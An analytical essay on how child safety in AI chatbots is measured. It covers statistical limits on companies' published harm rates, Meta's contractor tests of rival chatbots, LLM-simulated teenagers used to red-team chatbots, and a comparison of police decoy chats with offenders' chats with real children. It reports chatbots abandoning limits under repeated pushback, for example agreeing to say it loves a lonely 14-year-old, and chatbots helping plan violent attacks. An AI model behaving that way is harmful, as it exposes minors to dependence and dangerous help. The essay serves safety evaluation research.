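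The bound also explains why testers don't answer the companies by chatting as an ordinary teenager would. At Meta's rate, they would see one sexual response in every 5,000 on average. To show with ordinary chat that the true rate was no higher than 0.02%, they would need about 15,000 independent responses without a failure, nearly four times the number of prompts in the institute's assessment of ChatGPT. The only practical way for outsiders to learn anything about these failures is to test the situations where they are likely.

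### Who holds the data

Testifying for Common Sense Media before a Senate subcommittee, Torney (2025) said "This is not a theoretical problem" because children are already using chatbots on a massive scale. The institute's survey found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds in its sample had used an AI chatbot. With so many users, even a very low rate of harm produces many cases. That rate can't be determined from the number of users, however, and the testers mainly respond that only the companies can know it.

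In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (2025), Torney asks companies to publish how often their filters miss harmful material and block harmless material, for each type of harm and each age group. He also asks for the accuracy of their age checks and anonymised totals of the incidents they record. He writes that companies sometimes give his organisation extra information for an assessment but often don't. He ranks OpenAI and Google among the more cooperative companies and puts Meta and Character.AI in the lowest group.

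The filter error rates matter because nobody reads all of a chatbot's responses to minors, so software presumably decides which ones count as sexual. If Meta's classifier caught only half of the sexual responses and flagged no harmless ones, the true rate would be 0.04%. The published rate could as easily be too high. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, such as, perhaps, a frank answer to a question about puberty, would account for half of Meta's 0.02%. The published percentage also came without a definition of "sexual content", so it is unclear whether it includes a romantic scene that stops at kissing.

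Testers, like Meta, choose which replies to count. But ParentsTogether Action says it has published its transcripts, so a sceptic can recount the harmful replies, while nobody outside Meta can recount those behind the company's 0.02% figure.

The denominator is also a problem, because "users under 18" most likely means users whose accounts give an age under 18. A 14-year-old who signed up as a 19-year-old would then be counted as an adult. Torney writes that his organisation's testers have repeatedly found that determined children can get around age checks in minutes. OpenAI's age estimation also failed to catch the institute's adult-registered accounts.

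The published rate is probably too low because it leaves out children registered as adults, who have the fewest protections. By the end of 2024, according to The Wall Street Journal, Mark Zuckerberg had approved a plan to bar registered teenagers from the chatbots that users build on Meta's platforms. A child with an adult account could still use them. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the responses to minors go to children registered as adults, and that sexual content is ten times as common in those responses as in the rest. The true rate for minors would then be 0.8 × 0.02% + 0.2 × 0.2%, or 0.056%, nearly three times the published rate.

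None of this proves that Meta's figure is badly wrong. If it were too low by a factor of ten, 99.8% of responses to minors would still contain nothing sexual, and the companies' basic point about ordinary use would still hold. But the effect on individual teenagers would be harder to dismiss, because in the earlier illustration the chance of at least one sexual response in 500 would rise from 9.5% to 63% if responses are independent, and from 0.5% to about 5% if they come in runs.

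The increase in hotline displays that OpenAI described to Fried is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If the figure is a plain count, it could rise simply because more teenagers were writing about a crisis. If displays rose by 20% while messages that warrant one rose by 40%, the share of those messages that get a hotline would fall by about 14%. To answer the institute, OpenAI would need to report that share and explain how it decides which messages warrant a hotline.

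### Meta's tests of its rivals

In June 2026 WIRED reported that Meta had been running similar tests on its competitors. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026) summarises the investigation. Hundreds of contractors, managed by the firm Covalen, created dummy accounts for users under 18. They sent prompts and images to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI and logged the replies in spreadsheets. One round of more than 45,000 prompts finished in August 2025, four months after Meta had dismissed the Journal's testing as manufactured, and the work was still under way in April 2026.

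The contractors' prompts were no more typical of teenagers than anyone else's. WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, many written in the voice of a child in crisis. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239, or about 6%, involved sex or romance. The contractors were trying to get answers that the chatbots' safety systems are supposed to block.

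Meta did not deny any of this. A spokesperson defended the testing and benchmarking of chatbot responses as "a responsible, industry-standard practice", and said that Meta does not train its own models on the results. Meta evidently believes that an adult with a fake teenager's account and a list of worst-case prompts can learn something worth paying for about how a chatbot treats minors, so it can't consistently argue that such a test is worthless because an adult staged it.

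Meta can consistently treat a benchmark's ranking of products as informative without accepting that the failure rate in the test is the failure rate in use. A benchmark sends the same prompts to every product, so the weight on each scenario, w(s), is the same for all of them, and any difference in the results comes from the products' failure rates, f(s). The percentages can still be artificial. The contractors also seem mostly to have sent prompts and recorded replies, so Meta can still object to tests in which reporters spend hours on one conversation.

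Comparing products is one of the better ways to answer the charge that such tests are "manufactured". Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that when the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN put the same violent scenarios to ten chatbots, eight were willing to help, but Anthropic's Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attacker. If the scenarios had been so contrived that any chatbot would fail them, Claude would have failed too.

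Meta's rivals objected to the testing. Character.AI said it violated the company's terms of service. Google said that it had not approved the work and that its own checks showed Gemini responding in line with its policies. Here again, a company is citing private data against an outsider's test. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organisation Humane Intelligence and reviewed a sample of the prompts, disputed that a long project with accounts "masquerading as children" is industry standard. She suspected that safety was a cover for anticompetitive practices. Her criticism is about disguise and motive, so the results could be accurate even if she is right.

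The terms that Meta's contractors apparently broke also apply to the nonprofit testers. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Torney had told senators eight months earlier that his organisation's assessments technically violate the terms of nearly every major platform it evaluates. He wants a legal safe harbour for good-faith research. If a company forbids outside tests, keeps its usage data private and calls the tests that happen anyway unrepresentative, the public cannot check its product in any way the company would accept.

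Meta also runs such tests on its own products. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, an NYU professor and expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, cited internal tests in which the company's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time. The product had not been released, according to the headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), so no child encountered that rate. It is more than 3,000 times the 0.02% that Meta gave for real use. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the products and definitions differ, but they give some idea of how far apart test rates and real-use rates can be when one company supplies both. For a product already on teenagers' phones, Meta could publish both rates, along with how often teenagers get into the situations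 its red-teamers test.

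## The case for language models that play the child

Outsiders cannot make Meta publish those rates, but by having a language model play the child, they can run far more conversations than a handful of adults would have time for. Mock and colleagues generated 32,555 conversations for *SAFE-Teen*. At 15 minutes each, these would have taken human testers about 8,100 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person.

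Builders of user simulators have stronger arguments than volume. A simulator starts every conversation from the same instructions, whereas an adult improvising a troubled teenager will play the part somewhat differently by the fortieth time. Builders can also change one thing the teenager does and keep the rest the same. And no child or tester has to take part in the conversation, which matters when the subject is suicide or abuse. Someone still has to read transcripts afterwards, but only a sample of them.

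### How a simulator holds a conversation

KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* is a convenient worked example, because KORA, a group that builds public child-safety benchmarks, has put its code online. By default, KORA's software works like this:

1. GPT-4o writes a short outline of a child and a situation. Each outline combines one of 25 risks, one of three age bands and one of ten motivations. That makes 750 combinations, and with eight outlines for each, 6,000 outlines.
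2. GPT-5.2 expands the outline into a full scenario, including the child's background, and a further step checks the result.
3. DeepSeek V3.2 writes the child's opening message.
4. The chatbot answers. DeepSeek, still playing the child, receives the conversation so far and writes the next message. Most conversations end after three messages from the child and three replies.
5. GPT-5.2 grades the chatbot's conduct as failing, adequate or exemplary.

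Most other simulators have the same parts. The simulator produces the child's next message from the profile, the goal and the conversation so far. The chatbot receives only the conversation, including the new message, and not the profile. A sad backstory therefore affects the result only as far as it shows in the child's messages, and every fault in the simulator also reaches the chatbot through those messages.

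Giving a simulated child a goal can bring the tester's agenda into the conversation. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* presents KIDBench, a benchmark in which Gemma-4-31B plays a child aged 7 to 11 for five turns. The model receives a scenario and a goal. One published goal is to ask innocent follow-up questions that gradually push the chatbot towards an explanation unsuitable for the child's age. Real children ask such questions without being instructed to keep pushing.

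Simulators are also less repeatable than fixed scripts. Every chatbot gets the same situation, but the child's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply, so two chatbots soon face different wording. KORA recommends using the same child and judge models across tests, and its software can regrade old conversations with a new judge or add turns to them. Testers can keep using the same models only while those models remain available. Anyone can archive DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemma-4-31B, whose weights are public, but OpenAI could withdraw GPT-5.6 Terra, which plays the teenager in *SAFE-Teen*.

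Mock and colleagues have also withheld their full scenarios, because some involve requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse. Outsiders can copy the method but can't rerun the same test. KORA publishes its scenarios, but a company could then train a chatbot to pass them.

### What the simulated child is made from

The simulators differ most in what they build the child from. Rath and colleagues started from personality adjectives and an interest. This produces varied personas with little effort, but GPT-4 generates what a "rebellious" child would want, so the quality of that variety depends on how well GPT-4 represents personality.

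Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, built four children from stages of development, the youngest aged 6 to 8 and the oldest 15 to 17. They used three controls:

- They limited the vocabulary with word lists from CHILDES, a database of children's transcribed speech.
- They capped the length of a message at 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the youngest child and up to 400 for the oldest.
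- They made the model's choice of words more random for younger children, as a stand-in for their more variable behaviour.

The length cap shortens the youngest persona's replies, but it doesn't limit how much of the conversation the model reads. The cap therefore doesn't limit how much of the conversation the child can keep track of, although the paper presents it that way.

The four chatbots that Murali and colleagues tested scored 0.797 out of 1 on average with the persona aged 9 to 11 and 0.715 with the youngest. They report this as an 11.5% drop, although the difference is 10.3% of the higher score. The scoring rules also changed with the persona's age. For example, a suggestion to meet up counts as high-risk with the youngest persona and neutral with the oldest. Part of the gap may therefore come from stricter scoring rather than worse replies.

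KORA starts from a list of harms, which ensures that rare ones get tested. An optional setting in its software matches the invented children to US census shares for age band, gender, income and ethnicity, one characteristic at a time, but it doesn't control what the children talk about. KORA reports that 47% of 1,144 conversations with 11 consumer apps were failing. This rate counts 26 risks equally, however often each comes up in real use. In an earlier KORA article, *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin asks AI companies for anonymised usage data, which could be used to weight the risks by frequency.

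The app test improves on most simulator benchmarks in one respect, because KORA's simulated child talked to the apps through their ordinary interfaces, with the default safeguards in place. Each app got 104 conversations, four for each risk, so its overall failure rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and its rate on any single risk is close to meaningless. Results that hold across many apps are more informative. Ten of the 11 apps accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without cautioning the child, and most handled explicit sexual abuse or hate speech better than grooming and manipulation.

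The scenarios in KIDBench come from public posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers describe what children ask. The researchers rewrote these posts as prompts. For grooming and sexual exploitation, they used recurring patterns in news coverage and child-safety discussions instead of victims' records, and a child psychologist and another reviewer trained in psychology confirmed that similar concerns arise in practice. Posts by adults are a reasonable guide to the questions adults overhear, but a poorer guide to those a child asks a chatbot because no adult is listening.

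Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, searched databases of reported AI incidents by keyword and found about 250, of which 90 were relevant to children and 13 described a conversation about schoolwork or education. A small model, Mistral-7B, then wrote five harmful requests for each of the 13. Kong added 65 harmless requests and used the full set to test three versions of Llama Guard, a filter from Meta that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. The filters caught only 48% to 51% of the harmful requests.

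An incident report is good evidence that a situation has occurred. But Kong notes that reported incidents tend to be extreme, and Kong told the model to leave out requests that looked innocent. The set is also narrow, since 37 of the 65 unsafe requests concern cheating. The requests are single messages with no conversation around them, so they don't fully simulate a child.

Children's own use of a chatbot is an even better source. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) grew out of a case study of how middle-school pupils used and sometimes misused a chatbot. Its prompts are fixed, however, so it can't show what happens after the first reply.

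The scenarios in *SAFE-Teen* come from clinicians who treat adolescents. The clinicians left out identifying details and recorded whether each scenario was based on a single case, several cases, a common pattern in practice or a plausible invention. A second clinician checked the age, wording and level of risk.

| Test | What the child is made from | Exchanges | Check on the child |
|---|---|---|---|
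| Rath and colleagues | Personality adjectives, an interest, a category of harm | 5 | No comparison with real children |
| Murali and colleagues | Developmental stages | 5 | Speech statistics, experts' sorting by age |
| KORA | Risks, age bands and motivations | Usually 3 | Experts' review of the scenarios |
| KIDBench | Adults' online accounts of children | 5 | Three annotators' ratings of 100 messages |
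| Kong | Reported incidents | 1 | Sorting of requests by topic |
| Mock and colleagues | Clinicians' cases | Up to 20 | Clinicians' ratings of realism |

In all of these tests, a better source improves the scenario but not necessarily the wording of the child's messages. A clinician may know what a 15-year-old with an eating disorder is hiding and may write her opening message, but GPT-5.6 Terra generates all her later messages.

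### SAFE-Teen's branching conversations

A scenario in *SAFE-Teen* describes the teenager, the people around them, the support they have and what they want from the chatbot. It also sets checkpoints, such as the teenager revealing at a certain stage that the adult the chatbot recommended can't be reached. The simulator chooses the wording, but every chatbot has to deal with the same central facts.

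The conversation can branch at three kinds of moment:

- The chatbot asks about something the teenager has kept back. The teenager says it plainly, shares part of it, hints at it or denies it.
- The chatbot suggests outside support or a specific action. The teenager agrees or declines.
- The chatbot refuses a request or sets a limit. The teenager accepts this, asks again in a different way or pushes back with emotional pressure.

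These nine responses, in various combinations, turned the 106 scenarios into 983 variants. With 18 chatbots and two sets of instructions, that would allow 35,388 conversations. The actual number was somewhat lower, probably in large part because some chatbots never reached the point of branching, for example by never offering help that the teenager could decline.

The advantage of copying a conversation is easiest to see by comparison with running two separate ones. If one adult plays a compliant teenager and another plays a defiant one, the conversations will already differ in dozens of ways by the time the chatbot refuses something. In *SAFE-Teen*, both branches have the same history h up to that point. For each pair, the researchers can calculate

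d = fail(h, pushes back) − fail(h, accepts),

where fail is 1 if the chatbot breaks the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and average d over many pairs. If the simulated teenager sounds slightly wrong throughout, both branches contain the same fault, and much of its effect cancels out. An unrealistic style of pushing back doesn't cancel, because it occurs in only one branch.

Mock and colleagues ran every test twice, once with no added instructions and once with a "teen-aware" prompt, which told the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17. Its instructions included encouraging support from trusted people, refusing harmful requests and avoiding romantic role-play and emotional dependence. With the prompt, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and every chatbot improved. Rates without the prompt ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates with it ranged from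 7.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, on a high reasoning setting, to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The improvement was largest where the prompt had named the problem. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, though many of those replies became only partly acceptable. Failures to keep a romantic or sexual boundary fell from 26% to 5%, while failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. An instruction can evidently stop a chatbot from playing a romantic partner more easily than it can make the chatbot notice a warning sign such as a teenager giving away prized possessions.

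Pushback made the chatbots perform 10 to 12 percentage points worse on three criteria when they had no added prompt. More than 80% of the chatbots did worse on these criteria.

| Rise in failures when the teenager pushed back on a limit (percentage points) | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Help with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Mental-health diagnosis | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
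| Medical diagnosis | 7.3 | 4.5 |

Declining outside help had an even larger effect on emotional dependence. Without the prompt, failures on that criterion rose by 17.6 points, and 17 of the 18 chatbots did worse. With the prompt, they rose by only 1.6 points. How openly the teenager disclosed a problem generally mattered less than how they responded to help or to a limit.

The saved reasoning of nine chatbots suggests why a refusal of help matters. In 6% of cases, the reasoning identified a risk but omitted or postponed a step the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused help. The judge marked 68% of the replies that followed as failures. A chatbot that respects a teenager's wishes can leave the teenager without the help they need, and single prompts would not have revealed this.

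The pushback figures cover only conversations in which the chatbot had set a limit. They exclude those in which it offered a diagnosis straight away, so the 11.8 points measure how well limits hold once set, not how often chatbots set them.

The persistence of the simulated teenagers is harder to assess. In one published conversation, a 14-year-old who has talked to the chatbot nightly for ten months asks it to say it loves them. The chatbot refuses twice, agrees to pretend at the third request, and says it without qualification at the seventh. Some lonely teenagers might well ask seven times, but others would feel embarrassed and close the app. A simulator instructed to push back carries on. If real teenagers give up sooner, the rise in failures will be smaller in real use than in the test.

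The judge model is another source of error. Ten clinicians scored 30 conversations to help choose the judge, with three clinicians scoring each conversation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the majority in 91% of the 612 cases where at least two clinicians agreed, but most of these cases concerned whether a criterion applied. In the 58 cases where both the majority and the judge scored the reply itself, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the clinicians was only 0.55 across all the cases, so judge error probably doesn't account for all of the disagreement.

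Judging errors inflate the overall rate, which counts a failure in any branch, more than they affect comparisons between branches. If the judge wrongly failed 5% of good replies and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful failure over nine branches, which is about the average, would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The errors probably aren't independent, since the branches share much of their text, and not every criterion applies in every branch. But a small error rate could still account for a noticeable part of the 43.3%. In the comparisons, wrongful failures occur on both sides and largely cancel.

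### What realism ratings can support

Mock and colleagues tried seven models in the role of the teenager and submitted two, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 Mini, to clinicians. Four clinicians read ten conversations, five from each model, without knowing which model had written which. They gave 24 ratings:

| Simulator | Very realistic | Mostly realistic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7 | 5 | 0 |
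| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 | 7 | 1 |

This was a sensible way to choose between two models, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If the two were equally realistic and the ratings independent, Terra would lead by at least this much in "very realistic" ratings about one time in five.

The ratings are much weaker evidence that Terra is realistic in general, because they cover only five of its conversations. If five conversations picked at random were all realistic, up to about 45% of the whole set could still be unrealistic, by the same calculation as for a clean test record. Clinicians also rated realism in the 30 conversations they used to choose the judge. Even if all 30 had been realistic, up to about 10% of the 32,555 conversations, or more than 3,000, could still be unrealistic.

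Three annotators rated individual messages from KIDBench's simulated child. They scored 70% as clearly child-like, found minor issues in 26%, and judged 4% not child-like. Each conversation contains five messages from the child, so if the faults are spread at random, about 18% of conversations include at least one message that isn't child-like (1 − 0.96⁵), and only 17% consist entirely of clearly child-like messages (0.7⁵). If the faults cluster, more conversations have none and a few have them throughout. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed on these scores.

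Ratings are good at catching gross faults. The *SAFE-Teen* clinicians looked for repetition, incoherence and implausible disclosures, which a reader can recognise without having met the particular teenager. Murali and colleagues publish sample messages that show why this is needed. In a scenario about getting help with fractions, the simulated 15-to-17-year-old agrees to help and offers to look it up, which is the assistant's role rather than the user's. Expert reviewers had nevertheless distinguished the four age groups fairly consistently (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). They could apparently recognise how old a persona sounded even if it wasn't behaving like someone with a question.

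Rating conversations one at a time also can't detect a lack of variety. If a simulator played the same articulate, mildly sarcastic 15-year-old every time, each transcript might deserve a rating of "very realistic", but the collection would represent very few teenagers. To detect this problem, the builders would have to compare the spread of simulated conversations with the spread of real ones.

It is also unclear what score a real teenager would get. The clinicians knew that all ten conversations were simulated, and they had no real ones to rate for comparison. Real teenagers can be incoherent and repetitive, so a clinician might mark some of them down. A stronger design would mix real conversations with simulated ones and ask the raters to tell them apart. It would also include adolescents among the raters, which *SAFE-Teen* did not. Clinicians may know less about what teenagers type to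 a chatbot than about what they say in a consulting room.

A high rating could even mislead builders. KIDBench put 500 questions to 13 models in three forms. The first gave no sign that a child was asking. The second implied a child through its wording, for example by mentioning a school friend. The third had no such hint in the question, but the instructions gave the user's age as 7 to 11. On a five-point scale, implying a child raised the average score by 0.89 over the plain question, and stating the age raised it by a further 0.78.

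Chatbots answer better when they can easily tell that the user is a child. A simulator that writes only "clearly child-like" messages will therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is for a 10-year-old who types a plain question with no sign of age. The 26% of messages with "minor issues" might be more useful for testing that case, if the issue was that they sounded older.

Murali and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this. They claim only plausibility for their personas, "not fidelity" to real children. They argue that it is already a concern if a chatbot fails with a plausible, trusting user who writes simply, though a pass guarantees nothing. This argument can show that a failure is possible, provided that the conversation itself is plausible. The conversations most worth rating are therefore the failures, which are also far fewer than the whole set. A panel could read a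 random sample of the failures on one serious criterion and estimate how many a real teenager might have brought about. But the argument can't support a precise difference between age groups, because an 11.5% drop depends on how faithfully each persona represents its age.

### Comparisons with real users

A simulator's builders can compare its language with transcripts of real children's speech. Murali and colleagues compared their personas with children in the CHILDES database on average utterance length, word variety and sentence complexity. The youngest persona's utterances averaged 4.2 units, compared with 4.1 for real children. Neither the youngest nor the oldest persona differed significantly from real children on any measure, with p-values from 0.08 to 0.21.

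This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a non-significant result means only that the test failed to detect a difference, and a test on a small sample can miss even a large one. The comparison also relies on CHILDES, which records speech, and children may type to a chatbot quite differently from how they speak. The published sample from the youngest persona is a single run of 65 words without punctuation, so its average utterance length depends entirely on where the researchers divided it into utterances. Even a perfect match on length and vocabulary wouldn't show that the persona asks for the same things as a child, or stops asking at the same point.

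Researchers have done a little more to check simulated patients. Mock and colleagues cite evaluations of mental-health chatbots from 2025 and 2026 that either compared simulated patients with text written by people or asked clinicians to assess the conversations. But most of this research concerns adults, and a chatbot may reply differently to simulated text even when it resembles what people write.

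Some evidence also suggests that simulated people express their traits more clearly than real people do. In one experiment, leading models labelled the stage of development suggested by answers to a 20-item sentence-completion exercise. When a simulator had written the answers, the models identified the intended stage with high accuracy. When real people had written them, agreement between the models and human raters was only fair, although the labels were often close. The two results were measured against different standards, since a simulator's intended stage is known and a real person's isn't. Still, a persona that expresses its assigned traits so clearly is probably easier for a chatbot to understand than a real teenager with mixed motives.

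KORA's article acknowledges that, although experts validated the scenarios, its team can't be sure the simulated child talks to AI as children do. It also says that short conversations miss what happens over weeks of use, such as a bond that builds slowly. This is a serious limitation for testing grooming, because 3, 5 or even 20 exchanges leave little room for a long process of gaining trust. A simulator can still test whether a chatbot keeps a sexual boundary or responds well when a child describes an adult's approaches.

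When there are no real conversations to compare, the next best evidence is agreement between simulators built in different ways. Tests with such simulators agree that models do better when the prompt indicates that the user is a minor. Herlin reports that all 32 models in KORA's test improved when the instructions stated the child's age, by 26 points on average. All 18 chatbots in *SAFE-Teen* improved with the teen-aware prompt, as did all 13 models in KIDBench with a stated age. These tests used different ages, topics, judges and ways of writing the child's messages, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one simulated child. The size of the effect is less certain because *SAFE-Teen*'s prompt also included instructions that overlapped with the marking criteria.

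The studies agree less about what goes wrong in longer conversations. *SAFE-Teen* found that chatbots under pressure gave diagnoses and medication advice they had at first withheld. In KIDBench, the quality of many models' replies also fell over five turns, but mainly because they gave more generic refusals and less emotional support, not because they produced more harmful content. Both findings may be right, since one simulator played teenagers who pushed against limits and the other played younger children who kept asking questions. The behaviour that builders write into the simulated child strongly affects which failure they find.

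The rankings differ as well. In Herlin's results, Anthropic's models had a median score of 75%, compared with 55% for OpenAI's. In *SAFE-Teen* without the added prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often than both of the Claude models tested, in all three areas of risk. The model versions and criteria were different, so neither result refutes the other. To isolate the simulator's influence, researchers would have to keep the chatbots, scenarios and judge the same and change only the model that plays the child. Mock and colleagues compared the realism of GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 Mini, but their comparison does not show whether the less realistic teenager would have produced different failure rates. If the rates were the same, many of the doubts about realism would matter less for that test.

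Real conversations would provide a more direct check. KORA's software can already grade recorded conversations without running a simulator, and it needs little more than the messages and a label for the risk. But researchers lack a set of anonymised conversations with young users that match the simulated scenarios closely enough to compare.

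## How decoys' conversations with offenders differ from children's

Grooming researchers have slightly more data, because a few police forces have let them read victims' chats. A handful of studies can therefore compare offenders' conversations with adults posing as children to offenders' conversations with real children.

Forensic linguists and criminologists who have compared decoys with children mostly conclude that the adults are poor stand-ins, for two reasons. Decoys behave differently from children because they are collecting evidence and must follow rules about what they may initiate. Stings may also catch different men from those who abuse children they meet online. These explanations are hard to separate because either would make offenders talk differently in transcripts. Better acting or looser rules might make decoys behave more like children, but would not change which men stings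 catch.

### What a decoy is trying to do

According to Ringenberg and colleagues, Briggs, Simon and Simonsen argued in 2011 that decoys' chats with offenders should be shorter, faster and more pointed than children's, because decoys want a quick arrest. Briggs and colleagues also argued that decoys show an eagerness that at-risk teenagers, who tend to be distrustful, do not.

According to Ringenberg's doctoral dissertation, *The DVL in the Details*, decoys are not allowed to make the first contact, suggest a meeting or begin sexual talk. They also tend to respond positively to remarks that would normally seem awkward or inappropriate, presumably because a rebuff might end the conversation before the offender has incriminated himself. Unlike a child, a decoy therefore has to wait for the offender to take each step and keep him interested in the meantime.

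Police stings can move quickly. In *Internet Stings and Operation Net Nanny*, Whichard and Kelley (2023) studied a Washington State operation in which officers may discuss sex only after the suspect has raised it. Of 299 arrests, 136 came within 24 hours of the first online contact and another 63 within the following 24 hours. *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats*, which covers 38 Australian police cases with real children, reports a median contact of 16 days. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since an arrest cuts a contact short and the Washington data leave out everyone who lost interest. Still, a sting that ends within two days provides no evidence of how the suspect would have behaved later in a longer contact.

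### Whom stings catch

Mitchell, Wolak and Finkelhor (2005), in *Police Posing as Juveniles Online to Catch Sex Offenders*, provide the main evidence for the second reason. They surveyed 2,574 US police agencies by post, then telephoned investigators about a sample of arrests for internet sex crimes against minors in the year starting July 2000. An estimated 25% of such arrests came from stings in which an officer posed as a minor. The sample included 124 of these sting arrests, and the researchers compared the men involved with men arrested for crimes against real children they had solicited online.

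The men from the stings appeared "somewhat less deviant" in their adult sexual behaviour and arrest history, but were just as likely to possess child sexual abuse images. *Investigators using the Internet to apprehend sex offenders*, a 2011 follow-up by Mitchell, Wolak and colleagues, adds that the earlier sting group was older and better off, more often worked full time, and had less history of violence.

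The Washington study appears to contradict this. Whichard and Kelley compared 235 sting cases that ended in conviction with 3,534 other convictions for similar offences against children. Both groups had an average age of about 38 and were nearly all men, and they did not differ significantly on 14 of 15 measures of criminal history. The exception was misdemeanour assault, for which 8.5% of the sting group and 15.4% of the others had earlier convictions.

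The contradiction is smaller than it looks. The sting group's figure was lower on 12 of the 15 measures, equal on two and higher on one. The measures overlap, so these are not 12 separate findings, but they differ in the same direction as the 2005 results. Whichard and Kelley also counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01. For instance, earlier felony convictions for sexual offences against children were about half as common in the sting group (2.9% against 6.3%). A simple chi-squared test on those percentages gives a p-value of about 0.04, which many researchers would have reported as significant.

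Whichard and Kelley's comparison group is also less suitable than Mitchell's, because it includes people who had abused a child without using the internet to find one. In about four in ten of the Washington arrests, the officer had posed as an adult, so those men never chatted with a "child". The state's records didn't cover income, education or exposure to abuse images, and income was one of the ways the 2005 groups had differed.

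An officer can only catch men who are able and willing to talk to the character the officer plays, so the decoy can affect which suspects a sting finds. In Washington, the sting group had a smaller share of Hispanic men than the comparison group (8.9% against 16.1%), and the State Patrol pointed out that only English-speaking officers had run the first 18 operations.

So the two groups of men probably differ somewhat. But neither study looked at what the men wrote, and a man with no previous arrests may talk to a 13-year-old in much the same way as a man with three. Researchers could test this by finding men caught in stings whose computers also held chats with real children, and comparing how each man talked to the decoy and to the children, but none of these studies does that.

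### Persuasion and extortion

Chiang and Grant (2018), in *Deceptive Identity Performance*, studied what one offender wrote to children. A UK police force gave them about 2,500 transcripts from a man in his early twenties who had pleaded guilty to 45 charges. They randomly selected 20 transcripts of at least 100 lines, each with a different child, and divided the text into "moves", which are stretches that each serve one purpose in the conversation, such as greeting someone or assessing risk.

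Most of the 19 moves Chiang and Grant found were familiar from research on decoys, but overt persuasion and extortion were not. In overt persuasion, which appeared in more than half of the 20 interactions, the man openly pushed a child to comply instead of trying to gain the child's trust. In extortion, which appeared in fewer than half, he used threats. Chiang and Grant had found neither move in their earlier study of chats with vigilante decoys.

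They acknowledge that this man may be unusual but think the decoys are the more likely explanation. An offender talking to real children has to deal with distrust and rejection. If a decoy never quite refuses, the offender has no reason to apply pressure.

The earlier sample had only seven transcripts, according to Seymour-Smith and Kloess (*A discursive analysis of compliance, resistance and escalation to threats*, 2021). Schneevogt, Chiang and Grant (*Do Perverted Justice chat logs contain examples of Overt Persuasion*, 2018) therefore searched 622 logs from the Perverted Justice corpus with software that finds word patterns. Overtly persuasive language was rare, and they found no extortion.

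The finding about extortion is the less informative of the two. If the search was reliable and the logs were independent, no cases in 622 means that the true rate among such chats is probably below about 0.5% (3 divided by 622). But the rate would be close to zero whatever the offenders were like, because sexual extortion depends on compromising material about a real person, and an invented child has none. Decoy chats therefore omit a serious form of abuse, but its absence is weak evidence that the men in them were less inclined to it.

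Persuasion is a better test, because an offender can pressure anyone who hesitates. The weak point is the search, because software finds typical wordings more easily than hints, and Seymour-Smith and Kloess observed that threats to real children were not always explicit. The search may have missed some pressure in the 622 logs, though probably not so much that pressure was typical.

### How much one offender can prove

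Even one offender's case shows that real children face things that decoy chats rarely contain, so the Perverted Justice corpus is not a complete record of what offenders do.

One man cannot show how common these things are. His 20 chats are not 20 independent observations, since they share his habits. If ρ is the correlation between two chats by the same offender, 20 chats from one man are worth about

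20 / (1 + 19ρ)

chats from 20 different men. At a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, that comes to fewer than two. He was also an extreme case to begin with, having contacted some 2,500 accounts under invented identities.

Chiang and Grant found that one offender had much longer spells of friendly talk and far less sexual talk under one of his identities than under the others. Police checks suggested that this identity was also the closest to his real self. A sample of only those chats would have made him look like a different kind of offender.

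Seymour-Smith and Kloess studied a second man, who posed as a teenage girl to five boys aged 13 to 15. He too turned to threats when the boys resisted. This makes it less likely that Chiang and Grant's offender was atypical, but two men are still a very small sample, and police and researchers chose both cases. Seymour-Smith and Kloess began with two offenders and dropped one because his chats were too short.

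This worry applies much less to the Australian study, because each of its 38 chats comes from a different offender. The authors counted 3,235 moves and classed 490 of them (15%) as managing a child's resistance, the second most common move after expressions of sexual interest. More than half of the 490 came directly after a sexual message. Most of the methods were milder than extortion and included apologies and reassurance, but when these failed, some of the men applied open pressure or made threats. The 15% is therefore not a rate of coercion, and the paper does not report how many of the 38 offenders used pressure or threats.

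Nor did the Australian researchers apply their coding to decoy chats. They offer two other explanations for why their results differ from earlier ones: their method of analysis and the age of the earlier data. The vigilante decoys worked in regional chat rooms that few people now use, while the Australian chats took place from 2017 to 2019 on social media and messaging apps with built-in cameras. Some of the difference between decoys' and children's chats may therefore be due to when they took place. That can't explain all of it, since Chiang and Grant's offender was already using extortion between 2009 and 2011.

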